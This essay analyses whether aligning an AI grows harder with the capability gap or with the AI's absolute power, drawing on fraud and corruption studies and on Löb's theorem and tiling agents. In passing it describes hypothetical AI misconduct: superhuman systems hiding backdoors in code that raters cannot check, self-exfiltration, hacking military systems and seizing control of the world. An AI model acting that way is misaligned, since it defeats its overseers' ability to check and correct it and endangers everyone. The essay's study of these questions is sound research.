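# Whether the difficulty of aligning an AI depends on the capability gap or on the AI's absolute power

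## The two views and what each predicts

AI alignment is the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend and checking that it has them. Most people who discuss the problem assume that the makers are human, but some plans for building superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses people in every domain, rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment work. It therefore matters why alignment is difficult. Humans might find a superintelligence hard to align because it is so much more capable than they are, in which case an equally capable AI would avoid most of the difficulty. But the difficulty may instead come from how much a superintelligence can do, and then an equally capable AI would face it too.

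Two writers on an internet forum came to this question while arguing about whether competition will go on shaping the values of AI systems indefinitely. An AI that insists on successors with its own values has to put some effort into making sure they share them. An AI that is content for any successor to hold power avoids that effort, and over many generations this advantage could decide which values survive. One writer thought the effort would be close to nothing because these minds would be vastly powerful, and that anyone who expects a lasting disadvantage should explain why alignment would take such minds more than five minutes. The other answered that the problem gets harder as the minds to be aligned become more capable. In this writer's view, a superintelligence could almost certainly align a human-sized mind in five minutes, but it was much less clear whether it could align another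 superintelligence that fast.

The reply doesn't show that powerful systems are harder to align. A superintelligence has an enormous advantage over a human-level mind it is trying to align, but none over another superintelligence, so almost anyone would expect the second task to be harder. To separate the two views, we have to compare a superintelligence aligning another superintelligence with a human aligning another human, since neither has an advantage.

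### Terms

The *aligner* is the person, company or AI that tries to give a system its goals and to check that it has them. The *target* is the system being aligned. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the target is than the aligner. It is zero when they are equally capable and negative when the aligner is more capable. A system's *level* is its absolute capability, regardless of who is aligning it.

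*Power* is how much a system can change in the world. It depends on the system's level, on its access to money, machines, networks and people, and on what others can do to stop it. A system can have a high level without much power, as when a chess program plays far better than any human but has no power beyond the board. A mediocre official with launch codes has a great deal of power because of that access.

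"Aligned" is easy to confuse with "kind". In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people who are aligned with ants. They do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than looking after them as a thoughtful human would understand it. One of his imagined societies lets a disease spread that its members could have stopped had they spent some time learning about the world, and he counts that vision of alignment as falling short. The capability gap here is about as large as a gap can be, yet "aligned" still has a clear meaning. But the ants have no way to bring such humans about, or to tell whether they had succeeded.

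### Difficulty as a function of two capabilities

D(a, t) is the difficulty that an aligner of capability a faces in aligning a target of capability t. Proponents of both views more or less agree that D goes up if t rises while a stays fixed, and goes down if a rises while t stays fixed. They disagree about what happens to D when a and t rise together.

On the *gap view*, D depends only on the difference t − a. Raise both capabilities by the same amount k and nothing changes:

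D(a + k, t + k) = D(a, t)

Two superintelligences are then in the same position as two humans. A *successor* is a more capable system that an existing one builds or helps to build. A superintelligence that builds a slightly more capable successor is in the same position as humans would be if they built something slightly more capable than themselves.

On the *power view*, D(a + k, t + k) is larger than D(a, t) whenever k is positive. Its defenders argue that a more powerful target's failures do more harm, that it has more ways to fail, and that less error is tolerable. They can accept that the gap matters, but they hold that it doesn't account for all of the difficulty.

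A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that D falls. Aligners might improve faster than their targets become harder to align, for instance because later aligners can reuse the alignment theory that earlier ones worked out. The writer who asked about five minutes was leaning this way. Humans have never aligned one another in five minutes, so two superintelligences who could would be doing better than two humans.

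∂D/∂a is the change in difficulty as the aligner improves (negative), and ∂D/∂t is the change as the target improves (positive). Their sum is zero on the gap view, positive on the power view, and negative on the third possibility. The dispute is about the size of the effect of level. Taken literally, the gap view is the easiest of the three to refute, because any such effect, however tiny, would refute it. The sensible version of the gap view is that level matters so little compared with the gap that it can be ignored. Similarly, a power view on which level adds a hundredth of a percent would be true but uninteresting.

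Few people have stated the gap view outright, but a contributor to the forum discussion *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* comes close. The contributor argues that an AI could hold good values while it is less intelligent than humans, then drift away from them unnoticed as it grows. It could also store copies of a plan in several places, so that rewiring its circuits would not remove the plan, and humans are bad at finding a particular thought in a network the way a programmer finds a bad line of code. The contributor concludes that only an equally intelligent AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across tasks) could reliably align an AGI.

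Every premise in that argument is about what *humans* would miss, so the argument does show that the gap does harm. But it gives no reason to think that an equal would catch what humans miss. Even if equality is necessary, the gap view also requires that equality be as good a position at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom.

### Ratios, differences and scales

A difference in scores is often a better measure of the capability gap than a ratio. People often state the gap view in terms of the aligner's capability *relative* to the target's, which naturally suggests a ratio, but ratios only make sense on a scale with a real zero, and skill ratings lack one. Adding a thousand points to every chess player's rating would change the ratios between ratings, but not the differences between them or the odds in any game. A difference works best on a scale like Elo, where it gives the odds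 that one player beats the other.

Some quantities related to capability do have a true zero, such as the computing power used in training or the hours a task would take a person, so their ratios are meaningful. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so t − a can represent either a ratio or a difference once the scale is fixed.

Suppose humans score 10 on some capability scale and try to align an AI that scores 20. Later, an AI at 100 tries to align one at 110. The gap view makes no definite prediction about either job until its holders specify how to measure the gap. The difference is 10 points in both cases, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1. The view therefore predicts that the two jobs are equally hard if the gap is a difference, and that the later job is much easier if the gap is a ratio.

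Peers are the exception, because any scale that ranks systems in the same order rates them as equal. When a equals t, the difference is zero, and the ratio is one on every scale that has ratios. Researchers can therefore test, without first settling on units, whether aligning a peer is equally hard at every level. The two views disagree most clearly on this claim.

(Capability is not really one number, either, and two systems with equal totals can differ widely skill by skill. A peer on average may be far ahead in the one skill that matters for deceiving its aligner.)

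### Why experience so far cannot settle it

Humans have done nearly all the alignment work so far, so the aligner's capability (a) has stayed roughly fixed while the AI's capability (t) has risen. The gap and the AI's absolute power have therefore grown together by about the same amount, and either could explain any trend in difficulty.

Three invented rules show how complete the confusion is. Put human capability at 100 and suppose that difficulty follows one of these:

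- gap view: D = 100 + (t − a)
- power view: D = 100 + (t − a) + ½(a − 100)
- falling difficulty: D = 100 + (t − a) − ½(a − 100)

When the aligner is human, a is 100 and the last term is zero, so all three rules reduce to D = t. No amount of data from human aligners could therefore distinguish them. But if a system at 200 aligns a peer at 200, the rules give D values of 100, 150 and 50 respectively.

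Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, describes the real-world version of this in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT's good behaviour, in which the system tries things, people rate the results, and training strengthens whatever they rated well. This depends on *oversight*, the ability to judge a system's behaviour well enough to correct it. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, a human rater won't know whether the code contains a security backdoor. Aschenbrenner compares humans supervising true superintelligence to first graders supervising people with several doctorates. For the somewhat-superhuman systems that come earlier, he thinks a smart high schooler supervising a PhD graduate is a better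 comparison.

All of that is about the gap. But he expects AI to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in perhaps less than a year, and the consequences of failure become more severe over the same months. At the start, a failure means that a chatbot said a bad word. By the end, it could mean that a superintelligence has copied itself out of its makers' computers and is hacking the military. He also expects unfamiliar designs, systems that probably no longer reason in readable English, and an arms race that may leave nobody time to think. If alignment failed during that year, an observer could blame the gap, the stakes, the new designs or the hurry, and the evidence would fit each explanation.

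The distinction between the two views hardly matters for a warning addressed to human developers, because their capability stays about the same, so the gap grows whenever the AI's power does. It matters in the second half of his plan, where somewhat-superhuman systems take over alignment research and finish it once people are confident they can trust them, because the aligner's capability then grows too. If the gap view is right, alignment gets no harder as long as each new aligner is nearly as capable as the AI it aligns, whereas the power view predicts that it still gets harder as the AIs become more powerful.

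Even among humans, a has varied somewhat. As models improved, developers hired better judges. Situational Awareness describes the pay of human raters rising from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for difficult science questions within a few years. Developers can also give a rater an AI assistant that points to the suspicious line among the million. Both methods raise the aligner's capability, and both suggest that doing so helps, which nobody disputed. But this variation in a is small compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence. Experiments in which one AI model supervises another can vary a and t separately, but so far only at capability levels well below the ones in question.

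Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, define ordinary alignment by the gap between an AI and a human. They score both on a single measure of how satisfactory their behaviour is, covering competence at tasks and conformity to values, and call the AI aligned when the scores differ by less than some small amount. This definition fails for superintelligence, where human performance is a minimum rather than a target. Scale is also a problem, because they define superintelligence as a system whose capability is "much greater" than a human's and concede that "much greater" is undefined for capability so far outside the human range.

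They try to avoid this problem by locating the gap within the AI, between its capacity (the information, knowledge and skills it has absorbed) and its capability (how well it acts on them). Current language models, for instance, can often recognise harmful content but still fail to behave accordingly, which they compare to the gap between intention and behaviour that psychologists study in people. They define superalignment as making the AI's lead over humans in capability match its lead in capacity, without changing its capacity.

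Kim and colleagues' definition concerns only the target: they want to close the distance between what it knows and what it does. Replacing the human supervisor with a superintelligent one would not change that distance, so the definition does not support the gap view. Their explanation of why the job is hard, however, does concern the gap. They argue that even the most capable human cannot supply reliable training signals for tasks beyond human understanding, and they give the example of a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that presents a novel proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A better mathematician would help there, so this explanation is the part of their account that bears on what a superintelligent aligner would face.

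### What "power" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from using "power" to mean three different things. The first is the AI's power over whoever is trying to align it, meaning whether it can deceive, outmanoeuvre or overpower them. The second is its power relative to everyone else, which depends on who else is around and how strong they are. The third is what it could physically build or destroy if nobody interfered.

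One superintelligence could be aligning another in a world otherwise full of humans, or in a world with thousands of systems as capable as these two. In both worlds, the target has no advantage over its aligner, just as one human has no great advantage over another. In the first world, the target is far more powerful than everyone except its aligner, while in the second it is about as powerful as everyone else. What it can physically do is the same in both worlds, and far beyond what a person can do.

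If power over the aligner is all that counts, the gap view is nearly true by definition, because peers have no such power over each other. The case for the power view rests on the other two quantities. In the world of humans, nobody else could stop a target that gets past its aligner. Among thousands of equals, many others could help, but their help can come too late to prevent damage. Two equally strong armies, for example, can still destroy the country between them. Readers who find the power view obvious are probably picturing the bystanders, while those who find the gap view obvious may be picturing a contest between aligner and target.

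An AI's power can also rise without any rise in its capability level. Situational Awareness predicts that within a few years AI systems will be part of many critical systems, including military ones, because refusing to integrate them would mean losing to adversaries who did. The same model would then have far more power. For a fair comparison, D(a, t) has to hold access and surroundings constant while the two capabilities vary. Otherwise the comparison could favor the power view simply because the superintelligences had an army and the humans did not.

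### What "difficulty" can mean

Difficulty also has two parts, and a person can hold the gap view about one and the power view about the other. The first is the thinking, testing and computing needed to bring the chance of serious failure down to a given level. The second is the *required reliability*, the highest chance of serious failure that is acceptable for a system of a given power. For example, tightening a bolt on an airliner is no harder than tightening one on a lawnmower, but the airliner bolt needs a second inspection and a signature, and perhaps a third inspection, because it would do more harm if it came loose.

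Let W(a, t, r) be the work needed to get the chance of serious failure below r. Suppose, as the gap view holds, that W stays the same when a and t rise together and r is fixed. If the acceptable r shrinks as the target's power grows, the total work still rises. Two people could then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether alignment had become harder. Of the three reasons behind the power view, the extra ways to fail affect how much work a given r requires, while the harm from failure and the lower tolerance for error affect which r is acceptable.

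The unit used to measure difficulty also matters. A very fast mind could do an enormous amount of thinking in five minutes, so two superintelligences might go through as many steps as two humans but finish sooner. Difficulty would then fall when measured in time but not in steps. For the forum dispute about competition, the relevant unit is the share of its resources that an AI must give up to be sure of its successor, because a careless rival saves that share.

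The table compares the job of a superintelligent aligner with the job humans would face across an equal gap, holding access and surroundings constant. Every row except the peer row requires an agreed scale for measuring the gap. The two views disagree least about a much weaker target, since everyone expects that job to be easy, provided "much weaker" means something like a human-level mind. They would disagree again about a target far below its aligner but still far above humanity, because its failures would still be very harmful to everyone except the aligner.

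| Target | Gap view | Power view | If difficulty falls with level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peer | As hard as one human aligning another | Harder than one human aligning another | Easier than one human aligning another |
| A slightly stronger successor | As hard as humans aligning something slightly above human level | Harder than that | Easier than that |
| A much weaker, human-level mind | Easy, exactly as easy as humans aligning something equally far below them | Easy, though less so than for humans across the same gap | Easier even than for humans across the same gap |

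## How well humans align other humans

If the difficulty of alignment depends only on the capability gap, two superintelligences would find it as hard to align each other as two humans do. Billions of humans manage to live and work together, but this is limited reassurance, because a person can behave well without sharing anyone else's goals, and some of the reasons for behaving well disappear once that person has enough power.

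Humans are also the closest thing we have to a natural test of the power view. A president has vastly more power than a shop assistant but is not much more intelligent, so the capability gap is close to zero. The test is seriously limited, though, because a president's extra power comes from office, money and obedient subordinates, whereas a superintelligence's would come largely from its level of capability. If powerful humans are harder to align, then power matters even between peers, but it doesn't follow that a higher level of capability would have the same effect if everyone else's had risen too.

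### Good conduct without shared goals

Economists call the basic difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who has other goals, and the principal can't watch the agent all the time. In this report's terms, the principal is the aligner and the agent is the target.

Take a bookkeeper who doesn't care about her employer at all. She earns $4,000 a month, and the best other job she could get pays $3,000. If the firm fired her, she would lose that extra $1,000 a month for, say, two years, or $24,000 in total. She sees a way to steal $5,000. There is a probability p that the firm catches her, in which case she has to give the money back and loses her job. On average, stealing would gain her:

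(1 − p) × 5,000 − p × 24,000

If p is 25%, this comes to $3,750 − $6,000, a loss of $2,250, so she stays honest. Stealing would pay only if p were below about 17%.

Now the firm promotes her to finance director. She could take $200,000, and losing this better-paid job would cost her $48,000. With the same 25% chance of detection, stealing now gains her $138,000 on average. To keep her honest, the firm would have to catch more than 80% of such thefts, or raise the penalty to $600,000. Her goals haven't changed, and she is no cleverer relative to her employer than before.

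In general, if G is the gain from cheating and L is the loss on being caught, the firm needs a detection rate of at least G / (G + L). This rate approaches 100% as G grows and L stays fixed, but it doesn't change if L grows in proportion to G. So the example supports the power view only where penalties grow more slowly than the gains from cheating. Prison can close much of that gap for a finance director, but L may be close to zero for someone who controls the courts.

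A conscience would also keep her honest in both jobs if stealing would make her feel so guilty that she'd pay $150,000 to avoid the feeling. But while she is a bookkeeper, her employer can't tell whether she has such a conscience, because she would behave the same way without it. Five years of perfect accounts are therefore weak evidence about what she would do as finance director.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar example in a September 2025 talk. An office worker with access to the company's accounts might have a real chance of embezzling money, and nobody relies only on the worker's "saintliness" to prevent it. Security makes success less likely, while the law and other people's opinions discourage the attempt. Carlsmith then imagines that the worker has countless ways to take the money and no risk of punishment. The worker is then more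 likely to take it, even with the same motives. He expects AI systems to have more and more options like this as their power over humans grows.

### Fraud by people with more access

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys real fraud cases every two years. For its *Report to the Nations* (2026), it asked its members between July and September 2025 to describe the largest case each had investigated of someone defrauding their own organisation. Each investigation had to be complete and have taken place since January 2024, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these came from 143 countries.

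Employees below management level committed 41% of the frauds, managers another 41%, and owners or executives 16%, according to ACFE's *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), the press release for the survey. The median loss was $104,000, but the mean was $1,457,000 because a minority of cases involved very large losses. The median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times the median for employees, according to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a summary of the findings.

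This is good evidence that a failure does more harm when the person has more power, but much weaker evidence that powerful people fail more often. If owners and executives made up 4% of the staff in these organisations (an invented figure), their 16% of cases would be four times their share. But the survey asked each investigator for their *largest* case, which favours frauds by people who could reach a lot of money. It also includes no honest executives, so it can't show what share of executives steal. And it leaves out undiscovered frauds. Frauds by owners and executives might go undiscovered more often, because they have more control over the records.

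Powerful people can also weaken the checks on themselves. Mondaq's *The ACFE Report To The Nations 2026*, a legal commentary on the survey, attributes a substantial portion of the cases to weaknesses including managers overriding controls, missing controls and poor review by management. In the bookkeeper example, p stayed at 25% after the promotion, but a real finance director may be able to lower it by choosing who checks the accounts.

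### Leaders when the checks weaken

Testing whether checks make the difference requires comparing people in the same job who face different checks. Brazil's mayors allow this comparison because they can serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run for re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used federal audits of municipalities chosen by lottery and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than those who couldn't. The difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, as one would expect if elections matter most when other checks are weak.

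Second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, and voters have chosen them twice. Ferraz and Finan tried to allow for such differences, but mayors were not randomly assigned to their terms. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided this problem with an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. He had randomly chosen villages told in advance that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then estimated what each finished road had cost, and Olken compared this with what the village had reported spending. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share of spending by eight percentage points, but a good deal of money still disappeared even when officials knew that auditors were coming.

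Removing an election or an audit gives a leader more power without changing anyone's capability. In both studies, people with more of this power behaved worse. That counts against a strong version of the gap view, which holds that a peer's good conduct should be about as easy to secure in any position. A defender of the gap view could reply that the mayors' goals were no harder to shape in the second term and that only their incentives had changed. That reply is fair, but it removes most of the reassurance the human comparison offers, because humans secure much of one another's good behaviour through incentives.

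### Whether power changes people

Power might also make people worse by changing what they want or notice. Bendahan et al. (2015) tested this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They made some participants leaders, who set the payouts for themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose to earn more while leaving the group as a whole with less. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers, and when they had a wider choice of payouts. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

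Since the researchers decided how much power each person got, the result can't be explained by greedy people seeking powerful positions. But it may not show that power changed anyone's character, because more followers can mean more money to take. The bookkeeper's promotion similarly led her to act dishonestly without changing her character.

Claims that power changes the mind itself have a poor replication record. Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and colleagues (2006) asked people to remember either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who remembered having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, which suggested that power makes people worse at taking another's perspective. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs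 3*, with participants from 20 university pools and an online sample, and did not find the effect.

In a study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that "power posing", or holding an expansive posture, changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried it with 200 people, participants said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their risk-taking changed.

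In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the most famous study of this kind, students randomly assigned to be guards became cruel to students playing prisoners. The study is also one of the weakest, because the researchers had coached the guards to be tough. Carlsmith mentions it as an example of how little rigorous behavioural science there is on humans. When Reicher and Haslam (2006) ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

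None of this shows that real power leaves people unchanged. Remembering a time when you were in charge is very different from governing a country for twenty years, and an experiment that could settle the question would not pass ethics review.

The main rival explanation for bad behaviour among the powerful is that people who want to misuse power work harder to get it. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had Indian students roll dice in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in Denmark, where more honest students were more likely to want to work for the state. Who seeks a job therefore seems to depend on what it offers, and jobs that bring bribes seem to attract people who would take them.

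If selection explains most of the bad behaviour at the top, then giving a person power doesn't make that person harder to align. But the aligner's task is still harder for powerful positions, because more of the applicants would abuse the power, and they have a strong incentive to look trustworthy until they get it.

### Trusting someone with everything

Even the most powerful humans so far have had to fear rivals, rebellion and death. We have to rely on thought experiments to judge how well aligned humans would be without these threats.

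In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposes the "god emperor test". An AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even if its makers let it become god emperor, able to do whatever it wanted. He thinks most humans would fail, even ethical ones, and gives the example of a seemingly kind and ethical college friend who said that, given the option, he would kill everyone alive and replace them with matter optimised to experience as much pleasure as possible.

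A student's remark about a choice he'll never face is weak evidence of what he would do, since people say alarming things in philosophical arguments without acting on them. One could also argue for more optimism, because generosity requires no sacrifice from a ruler with unlimited power, who would need only slightly more goodwill than malice to make most people better off. But such a ruler would still fail Clymer's test if they refused to give up power. Assuming that most people would pass seems unwarranted, given how many leaders have extended their own terms to keep far less power.

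(Clymer doesn't conclude that AI is hopeless. He argues that the first AI systems to do alignment research needn't pass the test, as long as they reliably follow instructions on research tasks.)

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the essay behind his talk, Carlsmith doubts that humans offered control of the world would do well either. He thinks people often assume, without good reason, that a human would either take control and rule well or turn it down because the world was already going in a good direction. Ruling well would take wisdom and benevolence that humans may not have. Power is also useful for almost any goal, so a person unhappy with where the world is heading has a reason to take it, just as a misaligned AI would.

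Yet humans do trust one another with dangerous options. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. In the talk, he imagines handing Bob a gun. His confidence comes from knowing Bob and from what people have learned about human behaviour in general, but he adds that Bob also wouldn't want to go to prison. A gun would give Bob power over one person in one room and leave the police, the courts and Bob's other friends in place, so trusting him with it requires much less than trusting him with power over the world.

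Carlsmith uses this difference to separate two standards for trusting an AI with an option as dangerous as taking over the world. The first is to understand and trust its motives as well as we could realistically hope to with a human. The second is to trust its motives as much as we would need to trust any agent's, human or not, to be comfortable giving it that option. He thinks it might not be very hard to meet the first standard, or even exceed it, with an AI of roughly human capability. But we ultimately care about the second, and he doesn't think we should give humans the option to disempower humanity.

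Aligning an AI as well as humans align other humans is a relative standard, while making it safe to put in control of everything is an absolute one. Carlsmith suggests that when an AI is smarter than humans, the natural comparison is with an equally enhanced human. Suppose the difficulty of alignment depends on the capability gap, so that a superintelligence can know another superintelligence as well as one human knows another. It would then meet the human standard at a much higher level of capability, but it might still be unwise to let its peer control everything.

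### What human aligners have and what they lack

Humans have a big advantage in aligning other humans, because evolution has already given people much of what alignment requires. People have similar brains, so they can often guess what someone else will do by asking what they would do themselves. They also tend to care what others think of them. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes this to an "Approval Reward" in the brain, which plays a large part in human sociality, morality and self-image, and uses it to explain why humans don't always seek power ruthlessly. Researchers disagree about whether powerful AIs would have anything like it. If they wouldn't, an AI aligning its peer would have to create something that is already present in the people human parents and employers try to align.

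Humans can also draw on a long shared history to predict how others will behave. Ideas like integrity and narcissism are crude theories of behavior based on observing a very large number of people. Two new superintelligences might have no such record of minds like theirs.

Finally, there is a rough balance of power among humans. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, a forum post arguing against AI doom, one commenter claims that an agent's chance of taking over the world depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of other agents, not on their absolute level. ACFE's fraud survey shows how much other people matter, since tips exposed 43% of the frauds and more than half of those tips came from employees. When three or more people committed a fraud together, the median loss was almost six times that for one person acting alone. A balance of power therefore protects people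 much less when those who should check one another cooperate instead.

On the other hand, human aligners have very poor tools. They can't open up a person's mind and edit a bad motive, or copy a job candidate a thousand times and tempt each copy differently. Controlled experiments on humans are slow and expensive, and, as Carlsmith points out, ethics and law rule out many of the most informative ones. With an AI, researchers can run huge numbers of tests at computer speed, change its training and then run them all again. He expects that AIs will soon face far more extensive testing than humans do even in positions where trust matters most. (No amount of safe testing can include a real chance to take over the world, however.)

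The difficulty D of one human aligning another reflects humans' particular advantages and handicaps as well as a capability gap of zero, which makes it harder to use as a baseline than it first appears. Two superintelligences might find alignment easier than humans do because they could edit and copy each other, or harder because they lacked a shared evolutionary past. We could not learn much about the effect of capability level from either result unless we could account for these differences.

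### How easy "as easy as humans" would be

Humans are reasonably good at getting acceptable behaviour from people with limited power. The investigators in the ACFE survey estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud. This is an expert guess, but if it's about right, most organisations survive a steady amount of misalignment among their staff. They survive because a typical fraud is small compared with the economy around it, and because somebody can usually still fire the culprit. Even so, the typical case in the survey went on for twelve months before anyone detected it.

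Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that humans don't perfectly share each other's values and would generally resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they are not currently trying to kill everyone. He also asks whether one human's values, pursued to the extreme, would produce a world that other humans found worthless. Ordinary life never tests this, because nobody is powerful enough to pursue their values that far without having to compromise.

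Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, and that future AIs will probably live up to those standards better than a randomly selected person would. He points out that current models are much nicer, more patient and more honest than humans. But these models have never had the chance to take over, so their good behaviour is limited evidence of how they would behave if they could.

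If aligning a superintelligent peer is as easy as aligning a human, it still takes supervision, and it works despite regular failures because others can step in, as in a decent company. That would be good enough for a superintelligence living among many equals who could stop it before it did much damage. Making a peer safe to trust with unchecked power is a different task, and humans have no record of succeeding at it with one another.

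## Whether a mind can verify its equal

Two people who trust each other also have similar brains, a shared history and the same police force, so it is hard to tell how much of their trust comes from being equally capable. Theorems in logic and computer science about one system checking another allow a cleaner comparison, because they hold whatever the systems are made of, and many hold at every level of capability.

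A system that requires proof cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but on some problems a weak checker can reliably catch a far more capable system lying. These results are consistent because vouching for everything a system will ever conclude is a much bigger task than checking one answer.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof in it. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to encode statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so a theory of numbers can also express facts about its own proofs.

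Write T ⊢ φ for "theory T proves the statement φ", and Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) for the arithmetical statement that encodes this fact. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1:

Con(T) = ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝)

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. For all of them,

T ⊬ Con(T)

In words, no such theory proves its own consistency. (An inconsistent theory does, but only because it proves everything.)

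In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a result about a more modest kind of self-trust. Take a single statement φ and ask whether T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". This sounds harmless, but T can prove it only if it also proves φ outright:

If T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. The consistency of T then amounts to "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1.

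If Con(T), the statement that a theory T is consistent, is added to T as a new axiom, the larger theory proves that T is consistent. But it can't prove its own consistency, and the same is true of each theory made by repeating the step. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies this to AI models that keep growing, and concludes that unrestricted self-verification remains impossible at every stage.

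### Why trust runs downhill

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for an AI that builds its own successor. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent AI acts only when it can prove, in a theory T, that the action achieves a goal G, which here is that nobody comes to harm. Building a successor counts as an action. The successor would follow the same rule and use the same theory.

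The parent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one. If it could work them all out in advance, it would have little use for a cleverer successor. Researchers call reasoning under this condition Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds smarter than one's own. A chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, and the parent likewise has to rely on what it knows about the successor in general:

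1. The successor takes an action b only after proving that b leads to G. So if it takes b, then Prov_T(⌜b → G⌝).
2. To approve the successor, the parent must prove in T that b → G, whatever b turns out to be.
3. It therefore needs to get from "T proves b → G" to "b → G", which means that T must prove Prov_T(⌜b → G⌝) → (b → G) for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove b → G for every b, including "release nerve gas over a city".

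No sound theory proves that releasing nerve gas over a city harms nobody, so the parent can't complete the argument and has to reject a successor that is exactly as safe as itself.

A parent system that reasons with theory T can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T proves the weaker theory sound. But that successor can approve only a system with an even weaker theory. If there are a hundred theories below T, each able to prove the soundness of the ones beneath it, the chain can last at most a hundred more generations. Eventually the theories become too weak to be useful.

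"Weaker" here describes the axioms, not capability. A parent that uses set theory could in principle approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic but thinks a million times faster, which would make it far more capable than the parent. So the obstacle does not mean that a mind can approve only minds less intelligent than itself.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the same difficulty. The first agent has to affirm every judgement the second might make, but it can't even affirm that its own reasoning is sound. He finds the problem much easier if the second agent is allowed to think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

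### What the ways around Löb's theorem give up

The simplest way around this problem is to ask for a slightly different proof. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) describes a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain to take the chocolate. If the program searches for a proof that all later programs will take it, then it can't accept a copy of itself, for the reason given above.

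Payor instead has the program look for a proof that the successor takes the chocolate and that each program the successor accepts will come with a similar proof. The program can now accept itself easily, because it never accepts anything without such a proof. But concluding that the whole chain will take the chocolate still requires assuming that the theory proves only truths. Payor also calls the method brittle, because it rejects a program that looks for a proof *that a proof exists*, although such a program seems to deserve acceptance too.

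Other researchers give up certainty. Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, and Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in the same year that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The system has access to each of its own probabilities to any precision short of the exact value, but nobody could feasibly build it.

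Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It keeps adjusting these probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy could exploit them forever. Over time, the system comes to trust its future self. For example, if it learns that its future self will assign a statement a probability of 70%, it assigns about 70% too. But the guarantee applies only in the limit, and early beliefs can be almost anything. An aligner that has one chance to align a dangerous target gains little from knowing that its mistakes will eventually stop.

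Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use expected value instead of requiring proof. They define trust as not wanting to modify the other agent when given the opportunity. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know what its future self will do.

The conditions are demanding. A modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must judge the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A 2026 working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate to be wrong by some amount ε and shows that the error carries through to the result without growing. For the agent to trust itself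 fully, ε would have to shrink to zero as it learns, and the note doesn't guarantee this.

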